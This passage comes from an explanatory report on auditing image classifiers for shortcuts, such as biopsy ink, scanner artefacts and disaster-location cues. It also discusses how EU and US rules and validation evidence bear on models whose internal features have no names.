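2. The software records OpenFlamingo's internal vector aᵢ for each image i. For each concept k, it fits a linear formula that predicts OpenCLIP's scores from these vectors. The weights of the formula, scaled to length 1, give a direction vₖ.
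3. The software calculates how the log-probability S of the word "malignant" changes when the vector moves slightly in that direction, averaged over all N images: ψₖ = (1/N) Σ ∇S(aᵢ) · vₖ. If ψₖ is positive, moving towards the concept makes "malignant" more likely.
4. It repeats the process on resampled sets of images and keeps the concepts for which ψₖ is reliably different from zero. Because it tests so many concepts, it divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by their number.

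This takes 60 to 90 seconds on one graphics processor, and going from 500 concepts to 20,000 adds only 8 seconds.

A simpler method is to correlate the concept scores with the model's answers, but this can mislead an auditor. Suppose a model detects pneumonia from the lungs alone, and the auditor's hospital puts a particular marker on most pneumonia images. The marker will correlate with the model's answers even though the model ignores it. Janizek and colleagues tested this with models trained on simple shapes, using a feature that counted against the positive label in training but accompanied it in the auditor's images. Their method got the direction of the feature's effect right in 92% of trials, compared with 18% for correlation.

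For skin images, the words "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) raised the probability of "malignant". The images that best matched these words mostly showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark a lesion before a biopsy. The ranking also suggested that the ink affected the prediction for dark skin whether or not the prompt included example diagnoses, but for light skin only when the prompt had no examples.

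To check this, the researchers generated pictures of bare skin and added four purple dots to each. The dots raised the log-probability of "malignant" in the conditions the ranking had predicted. An auditor who tested only one version of the prompt could therefore have missed the problem for light skin.

Other words, such as "collar", "teeth" and "hair", led to images of faces and scalps, which lowered the probability of "malignant". Generated pictures with those backgrounds confirmed the effect. However, the generated skin had no lesions, so this doesn't show that the model misses cancers on the face. The test also measured only the probability of "malignant", and a face might make both "malignant" and "benign" less likely by making some other word more likely.

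On chest radiographs, the word "wiring" pointed to pacemaker leads and other medical devices, which are more common in patients doctors already consider ill. Janizek and colleagues did not edit any radiographs to check this.

### How much depends on the list of words?

The names in the ranking were often wrong. Someone who read only the name "purpura" might have concluded that the model responds to a real medical sign, when it was responding to pen ink. The researchers found the ink by looking at the images. A wrong name can still lead researchers to the right pattern if OpenCLIP scores it highly on the images that contain the pattern.

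This also happened in the tests with simple shapes. The researchers expected "empty" and "filled" to be important for hollow and solid ellipses, but neither was significant, and the top-ranked words were "loops" and "spots". With a short list of expected terms, the method would have missed a feature the researchers had put there themselves. A long list helps but also lets in odd words. When another OpenFlamingo model separated photographs of fish from golf balls, the top 25 concepts for fish included "carp" and "freshwater" but also "syndicate" and "nunavut".

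Even when the right words were available, the ranking did not identify whether a model relied on an object's position (left or right, top or bottom). It might therefore have missed the shoulder position that saliency maps had highlighted in the COVID-19 radiographs.

Janizek and colleagues don't report what happens when the words that led to a discovery are missing from the list. Removing "tattoo" and "purpura" and repeating the ranking would test this. If "ink" or "purple" then led to the same images, the exact list would matter less than it seems. In a discovery gap, the method could work only if an existing word happened to match the images with the unnamed pattern.

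### Removing features linked to a scanner

Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, looked for unwanted features without using words. The task was to predict whether prostate cancer would return within five years of surgery. The data came from one centre in Hamburg, where 8,141 small tissue samples had each been scanned on two scanners, A and B. Because both scans show the same tissue, any consistent difference between them comes from the scanning.

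The researchers first used a pathology foundation model to turn each image into vectors, and an SAE to turn these into 3,840 features. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the scanner from the features, with positive weights indicating scanner B and negative weights indicating scanner A. They set the features with the highest positive weights to zero and trained a second linear classifier to predict relapse from scanner A's images.

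They tested it on new patients, on tissue from another part of the prostate, and on samples the laboratory had sliced or stained differently. The table shows the AUC for relapse, in per cent.

| Test images | Foundation model without SAE | All SAE features | 256 features removed | 3,500 features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 68.2 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| Scanner B | 68.6 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 69.1 |
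| Another part of the prostate | 65.4 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| Thin slices | 60.5 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| Thick slices | 58.2 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 59.6 |
| Long staining | 61.7 | 61.8 | 62.0 | 62.7 |

Removing 256 features made almost no difference. Removing 3,500 raised the average for the last four rows from 60.9% to 62.2%. Without an SAE, the average was 61.4%. On thin slices, all the SAE versions did worse than the original model. None of the images came from another hospital, so the study doesn't show whether the method would help at a new site.

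It is also doubtful that the gain came from removing information about the scanner. If the ranking runs from the most positive weight to the most negative, the 340 remaining features are those that most strongly indicate scanner A. The images in the last four rows also came from scanner A. The classifier may have done better because it had fewer features, or because the remaining ones suit that scanner. Removing 3,500 features at random would have been a useful control. Witte and colleagues used random removal to study how the images cluster but did not report its effect on relapse prediction.

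The search is still useful because it needs only a record of which scanner produced each image. The Gleason study, in which one scanner lowered the system's agreement with pathologists, also had several scans of each biopsy, so researchers could use the same search to find the features responsible. They could then look at the images that activate those features. In Hamburg, some scanner-related features were active on the empty background, but many responded to the same tissue in both scans and would have been hard to identify by eye.

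### Satellite models that learn the place instead of the event

Comparable audits of satellite models seem to be rare. The closest is Shibli, Nascetti and Ban's *Shortcut Learning in Geospatial Foundation Model Embeddings for Cross-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026). They used four foundation models to turn images taken before and after a disaster into vectors, then trained a linear classifier to detect whether a scene contained any damaged buildings. The images came from xView2, which covers 19 disasters, and BRIGHT, which covers 11.

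Researchers often test such a classifier on randomly chosen scenes, so scenes from the same hurricane can appear in both the training and test data. Shibli and colleagues also tested it on disasters absent from its training data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on damaged and undamaged scenes, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Information given to the classifier | Disasters in the test | xView2 | BRIGHT |
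|---|---|---|---|
| Images before and after | Familiar | 0.807 | 0.818 |
| Images before and after | New | 0.638 | 0.568 |
| Images before only | New | 0.577 | 0.571 |
| Number of buildings, no images | New | 0.629 | 0.653 |
| Type of disaster and sensor details, no images | Familiar | 0.725 | 0.600 |
| Type of disaster and sensor details, no images | New | 0.498 | 0.500 |

On BRIGHT, the image taken before a disaster predicted damage as well as the full before-and-after pair, although it can't show the damage. The number of buildings in a scene predicted damage better than the images did, partly because a scene counts as damaged if any building in it is damaged. If each building had a 5% chance of damage (an invented figure), a scene with one building would have a 5% chance of counting as damaged, and a scene with 40 would have an 87% chance. BRIGHT's post-disaster images are radar images,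 which the researchers fed to the models as ordinary pictures, so a pipeline designed for radar might make better use of them.

Shibli and colleagues point out that these tests show which cues are available but not which ones the classifier uses. To test what it uses, they swapped images between places within the same disaster and damage class, so that the before and after images no longer showed the same place. Balanced accuracy fell by only 0.021 on xView2 and 0.016 on BRIGHT. The classifier therefore gained little from comparing the same place before and after. The test doesn't identify what it relied on instead.

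Vectors from satellite models can also reveal location. In *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) predicted the coordinates of 284 European solar farms from AlphaEarth and Tessera vectors. They chose solar farms because these look much the same everywhere. The average error was 180 kilometres with AlphaEarth and 236 to 257 kilometres with two versions of Tessera, compared with 1,350 kilometres for random guesses. Four fifths of the farms were in Spain, so the errors may be larger elsewhere. A crop or poverty model built on these vectors could use location as a shortcut, but the researchers did not test whether any does.

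The nearest evidence for poverty maps is older. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) predicted wealth in ten countries from features computed with random image filters, which have no names. The rank correlation with survey data was 0.71 to 0.83 for whole countries, 0.51 to 0.74 among urban areas and 0.40 to 0.82 among rural ones. In every country, at least one of the urban and rural figures was substantially lower than the national one. Aiken and colleagues suggest that much of the national accuracy comes from telling towns from countryside. Some drop is to be expected anyway, because wealth varies less within towns than across a whole country. But an aid programme looking for the poorest parts of a city would still get lower accuracy than the national figure.

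Crop models can take a similar shortcut. Suppose one region harvests about 8 tonnes per hectare every year and another about 3. A model that always predicts 8 and 3 will score well overall but miss every drought. *Benchmarking the State of AI for Crop Yield Forecasting* (2026) therefore also subtracts each region's average and measures how well the model predicts what remains. *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* (2026) leaves out one of five African countries at a time, because earlier models had done much worse in countries they were not trained on. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (2026) found that existing wealth models also get worse when applied to other years.

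### What each method needs and what it would miss

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing at a new site or on a new disaster | Labelled images from there | Shortcuts that work in both places |
| Comparing groups, such as urban and rural | A record of each image's group | Groups that nobody recorded |
| Predicting from metadata without images | The metadata | Cues that appear only in the images |
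| Finding scanner features from paired scans | The same tissue on two scanners | Anything that looks the same in both scans |
| Ranking concepts | A word list, a model that matches words to images, and access to the target's internals | Positions, and patterns that no listed word fits |

Only concept ranking needs names from the start. The other methods work whether a pattern falls in a tool gap, an expert gap or a discovery gap, as long as it varies with something in the records.

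Concept names and scanner records can expose different shortcuts in the same images. If a pathologist marks a glass slide with a pen and two scanners then image it, the ink appears in both scans, so it doesn't help a classifier tell the scanners apart. Concept ranking could find the ink, but it would be less likely to find a slight difference in how the scanners render tissue, because few words describe that.

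Names are also useful after an audit has found a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues could swap the side markers because they could see what the markers were. An auditor can set an unnamed scanner feature to zero inside the model but may not know what to change in the image. Similarly, the damage audit shows that performance depends on whether the disaster is familiar, but disasters differ in their landscapes, their buildings and the sensors used to image them. The auditor would have to vary these separately to find out which one matters.

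None of these methods is likely to catch a shortcut that is present at every site, absent from the records and hard to put into words. Some models can recognise a patient's race from radiographs, which shows that such signals can exist, although auditors can check for this one where hospitals record race. Edited images could reveal others if the generator can draw the pattern and somebody notices the change.

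## What can an auditor or regulator conclude when part of a model has no names?

An audit usually finds some cues that the model clearly uses, some that made no difference when the auditor changed them, and many features that nobody has named. How much the unnamed features matter depends on what the auditor wants to claim. An auditor needs different evidence to claim that the model uses a cue, that it does not use a cue, or that it uses nothing else of importance, and unnamed features weaken the last claim most.

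### The evidence each claim needs

To show that a model uses a cue, an auditor has to change the cue, leave the rest of the image alone, and find that the output changes more than it does after control edits. Swapping the side markers on radiographs showed this for the COVID-19 networks. Such a result holds even if some of the model's features have no names. But the auditor may misidentify the cue, and an effect on a few images doesn't show how often the cue matters in practice.

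To show that a model does not use a cue, the auditor has to set a limit on its effect, because no experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero. Suppose an auditor adds pen marks to n randomly chosen slides and no grade changes. If such marks would change the grade on a share p of all similar slides, the probability of seeing no change would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

Let p be the share of grades that these marks would change. Setting the probability of seeing no changed grades in n slides to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. If no grades change in a test of 300 slides, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that these marks would change at most about 1% of grades. The limit holds only for marks and slides like those tested.

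Changing the image is a safer way to test for a known cue than removing features. If two features respond to ink, removing one may not change the grade, because the other still carries the information. Real ink on the slide affects every feature that responds to it, named or not. An auditor can therefore rule out a large effect from a known cue even when most of the model's features have no names.

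It is harder to show that nothing else matters, because there is no list of cues to test. In the Gleason grader built by Zafeiriou and colleagues, 3.4% of the features have names, and these carry a median of 42% of the activation on tumour tissue. The unnamed features could capture sound evidence that the outlines didn't cover, a scanner artefact, or both. The 42% doesn't measure how much the named features influence the grade, since a weakly active feature can have a large effect.

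An auditor could keep only the named features, set all the others to zero, and count how often the grade changes. If it hardly ever changes, the named features are enough to produce the grades on those slides. The Gleason grader would probably fail this test, since about half of its pattern 4 calls stayed the same when the named features for that pattern were removed. But a failure would be hard to interpret, because removing the 1,979 unnamed features gives the grading network an input unlike anything in its training data. It might misgrade slides even if those features carried no evidence about cancer.

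Passing the test would not show that the unnamed features are harmless either, because a feature that is inactive on the test slides may become active on a rare tumour or a new scanner. Checking the unnamed features one by one doesn't help much. If an auditor were 99.9% sure that each of the 1,979 was harmless, and the doubts were independent (both invented assumptions), the probability that all of them were harmless would be 0.999¹⁹⁷⁹, or about 14%. Features can also matter in combination, and there are almost two million pairs.

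The Gleason grader's grading network takes the sparse code as its input, so anything the autoencoder fails to capture can't affect the grade. Most systems an auditor will meet lack this advantage. If an auditor trains an autoencoder on somebody else's classifier, the classifier still uses the original vectors, so whatever the autoencoder misses can affect the output and is also unnamed. The missed part can be large. For example, the Gleason autoencoder's squared error was typically 16% to 27% of the original vector's squared length, depending on the dataset.

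### What EU law requires

Most of the duties in the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, such as deciding who receives certain public benefits. It can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an outside assessment under a law listed in Annex I. Those laws include the EU's rules on medical devices, so most diagnostic software would be high-risk in this second way.

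As adopted in 2024, three of the Act's articles deal most directly with explanations:

- Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.
- Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it.
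- Article 86 gives a person affected by certain decisions the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

None of these articles requires a description of the model's internal features. A hospital could explain that the software graded a biopsy as pattern 4, that a pathologist confirmed the grade, and how accurate the software is, without mentioning its features. The Act's list of technical documentation goes further and includes the system's general logic, the main design choices and the relevance of the different parameters. A regulator could try to read the last item as covering learned features, but a developer could also meet that requirement by describing how the model was designed and trained.

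*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the application of Articles 13 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The amendment took machinery out of the main high-risk regime but left medical devices in it, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A prostate grader sold to a private laboratory in 2027 and never significantly changed could therefore stay outside these rules.

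The amendment also lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for products already covered by laws that give equivalent protection. Medical devices could qualify, so it is not yet clear how much of Article 13 will apply to them.

The amendment did not change Article 86, and according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, obligations that the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates. Agent Liability EU's unofficial guide, *EU AI Act Article 86*, gives that date as 2 August 2026. However, the right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that make those systems high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. In any case, if ordinary diagnostic software graded a patient's biopsy, the patient would usually have no claim under Article 86, because such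 software is high-risk through Annex I.

The new Article 75a comes closest to granting a power to look inside a model. It allows the EU's AI Office to order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explanations relating to them. But it covers only systems the Office supervises, mainly those made by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they are built on, and those that are part of very large online platforms. A hospital's image classifier would rarely be one of them. The article also doesn't specify what the explanations must contain.

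Regulation 2017/745 already applies to medical devices in general, and Regulation 2017/746 to tests on samples such as biopsies. Both require software to perform reliably and repeatably for its intended purpose, and manufacturers must verify and validate it, manage its risks and support their claims with clinical or performance evidence. These requirements concern what the device does and don't call for an account of the features inside it.

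Satellite models can also have legal consequences. EU Regulation 2021/2116 introduced an area monitoring system for farm payments. National authorities use data from the Copernicus Sentinel satellites, or equivalent data, to observe farming on the land, and the result can affect whether a farmer qualifies for a payment. It is doubtful that Article 86 of the AI Act would entitle that farmer to an explanation, because the nearest entry in Annex III concerns essential public assistance, and a farm subsidy may not count. A dated photograph of the field might be more useful to the farmer, because it can correct the result without anyone explaining the model.

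### What US regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows what evidence the agency wants from manufacturers.

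The draft addresses unnamed features indirectly, by warning that many models are opaque and may rely on correlations that don't correspond to plausible biological mechanisms. Its main remedies are good data and thorough testing. Test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and the draft suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Manufacturers should report performance by patient group, site and equipment, with confidence intervals, and list known limitations. When clinicians provide the reference diagnoses, manufacturers should also assess how much those clinicians disagree.

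One passage recommends "a description of features". The phrase appears beside the feature selection process, the model's architecture and its parameters, so "features" probably means the inputs that developers choose for a model, not directions found inside it later. The description should be detailed enough for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent model. That is a demanding standard, but somebody could reproduce a network with thousands of unnamed features exactly without knowing what any of them responds to.

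The FDA draft defines transparency as communicating relevant information about performance and design in a form that people can understand and act on. It also cautions that telling users about a significant risk may not be enough to control it. If an audit finds that a grader performs badly on one scanner, a warning in the manual may therefore not be enough.

A model can also remain approved after its feature names stop being accurate. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans that let manufacturers make agreed changes to a model without applying again each time. If one of those changes is retraining, the names from an earlier audit may no longer fit. The agency is still working out its approach to generative AI, which includes software that writes radiology reports. In a discussion paper (FDA, 2026), it invites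 comments on how to assess such devices before and after they reach the market.

### Is validation better for patients than explanation?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam's 2021 paper, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, supports regulators' emphasis on performance. They argue that current methods can't reliably explain a model's decision about an individual patient, so rigorous validation is a more direct way to protect patients.

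If a heat map highlights part of a lung, the doctor still has to guess what the model found there. It could be the sign of pneumonia that the doctor sees, the sharpness of the image, or something else in the same place. People tend to assume the sensible answer, so the map can make a model seem better than it is. The explanation may also be wrong about the model. A doctor who relies on it has to trust both the model and the explanation, and often nobody has measured how reliable the explanation method is.

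Doctors use some drugs, such as paracetamol, without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they are safe and effective. Ghassemi and colleagues argue that a model could likewise be worth using if it performs well in careful tests, even if nobody can explain it. They still see a role for explanations in studying a model's overall behaviour, including in audits.

Later evidence supports much of this. In the chest radiograph study described earlier, a model's confidence predicted its errors better than how well its heat map focused on the chest did. Wrong feature names can also sound plausible. Another advantage of validation is that it tests named and unnamed features together. Zafeiriou and colleagues found that their system agreed closely with pathologists on Leica scans, which is evidence for the whole system, including the features that nobody understands.

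The most serious objection is that validation covers only the conditions tested. The same Gleason system did about as well on a second scanner but worse on a third, so a hospital with the third would have learned little from the good results on the first two. Testing at more sites helps, but it can miss a shortcut that works at all of them.

The comparison with drugs also has limits. A drug keeps the same chemical structure wherever doctors prescribe it, whereas a model may receive images from a new scanner or change when its developer retrains it. A drug can also fail in patient groups that a trial left out, but software changes more often, so its test results can go out of date sooner.

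Another objection is that validation describes groups of patients. A system that is right 95% of the time may still be wrong about a particular patient, and doctors want to know which cases to doubt. That is a good reason to want explanations, but current ones may not meet that need. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed an alternative, which is to stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes settings and build interpretable ones instead. This avoids relying on an explanation that only approximates the model. However, the concept bottleneck models discussed earlier often lost accuracy, and information could leak through their named concepts.

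Explanations are most clearly useful when they suggest what to validate. In the dermatology audit, a separate test confirmed the effect of a pink tint, but the researchers might not have thought to look for it without the edited image pairs. Ghassemi and colleagues' position is compatible with this use. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether each prediction should also come with an explanation, and there the case for validation is currently stronger than the case for explanations.

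### How explanations affected diagnoses of skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how explanations affect the people who read them, with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians.

The members of the public each classified 12 photographs as melanoma or a harmless mole. Half the photographs showed dark skin. The researchers chose the images so that the AI classified ten correctly and two incorrectly. Each participant judged every image twice, once with the AI's help and once without it. Some decided on their own first, and others saw the AI's answer first.

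Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. One group saw nothing more, while the other groups also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows each group's change in percentage points.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
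|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Plus a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Plus similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Plus a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The harm was significantly greater than with the prediction alone, although the overall differences between the four groups were not significant. People also tended to follow written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the text supported this diagnosis by noting that the two halves of the mole did not match, which sounded like medical evidence.

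An auditor also can't judge an explanation separately from the model's accuracy. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, the explanation would help overall only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5/11.3). The AI in the experiment was right 83% of the time. It might do much worse on an unfamiliar scanner or a rare disease, and users couldn't tell this from the explanation.

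The physicians had a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 cases, drawn from four main conditions and 30 others. The AI was right about 79% of the time on average. Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases. The AI's help raised this by about 21 points. The prediction alone gave the largest gain and the written explanation the smallest, at 17.7 points, but the difference was not significant.

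When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that expertise protected the physicians. The 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more, which supports this interpretation. But the physicians got only one case in nine right on their own and had few correct answers to lose, so the result is weak evidence that wrong advice is harmless. A physician can also switch from one wrong diagnosis to another, which doesn't affect accuracy but could change the treatment.

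Xu and colleagues measured the share of participants who were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians given written explanations, this share was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis. Average final accuracy was similar in both orders. They recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer.

Participants in the experiments saw only photographs, without the patient's history or an examination, and newer models may write more accurate explanations. A more important limit for an audit is that GPT-4V wrote its text to fit the classifier's prediction and did not report which features the classifier had used. The results therefore show how persuasive such text can be, but they don't show how doctors would respond to tested feature names. A list of named features might still mislead readers in the same way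 if they took it for the whole reason behind a grade.

### What an audit report could say about the unnamed features

None of the laws or guidance above specifies how to describe the unnamed part of a model, so what follows is an inference from the evidence so far.

An auditor could responsibly approve a model for particular conditions without naming every feature, because tests of performance cover the whole model. The report should then specify those conditions, including the scanners, sites and patient groups in the tests. It should list the cues that the model was shown to use, and give a limit for the effect of each cue that it was shown not to depend on. It should also state how many features are unnamed and what happened when the auditor removed them. For the Gleason grader, such a passage might read as follows, with invented results:

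> Of the 2,048 features, 69 have names. Setting the others to zero changed the Grade Group on 45% of 500 test biopsies. Some of these changes may come from the unusual input rather than from lost evidence. Adding pen marks to 300 slides changed no grades, so such marks probably affect at most 1% of similar slides. Agreement with pathologists was acceptable on two scanners and too low on a third. The auditors found no other shortcut but cannot rule one out. These results apply to this version of the model on the two approved scanners.

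Auditors can report that they found no other shortcuts, but readers can judge that finding only if the report also describes how the auditors searched. Unnamed features make it hard to support the stronger claim that the model has no other shortcuts. It would be wrong to write that the named features "explain 42% of the grade", because 42% is their share of the activation.

A hospital can monitor features that it can't name. During testing, the auditor could record how often and how strongly each feature is active, and the hospital could compare these records with new scans. If an unnamed feature was active on 0.1% of tissue squares during testing and on 5% after a change of stain, the hospital could tell that the new images differ from the tested ones without knowing what the feature responds to. It could then have pathologists grade a sample of the new slides before it relied on the software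 again. An unchanged record would be less informative, because the same features can be active while their connection to the disease has changed. The distance-based warnings for satellite maps have the same limitation. The hospital would still need to compare the software's results with pathologists' grades regularly.
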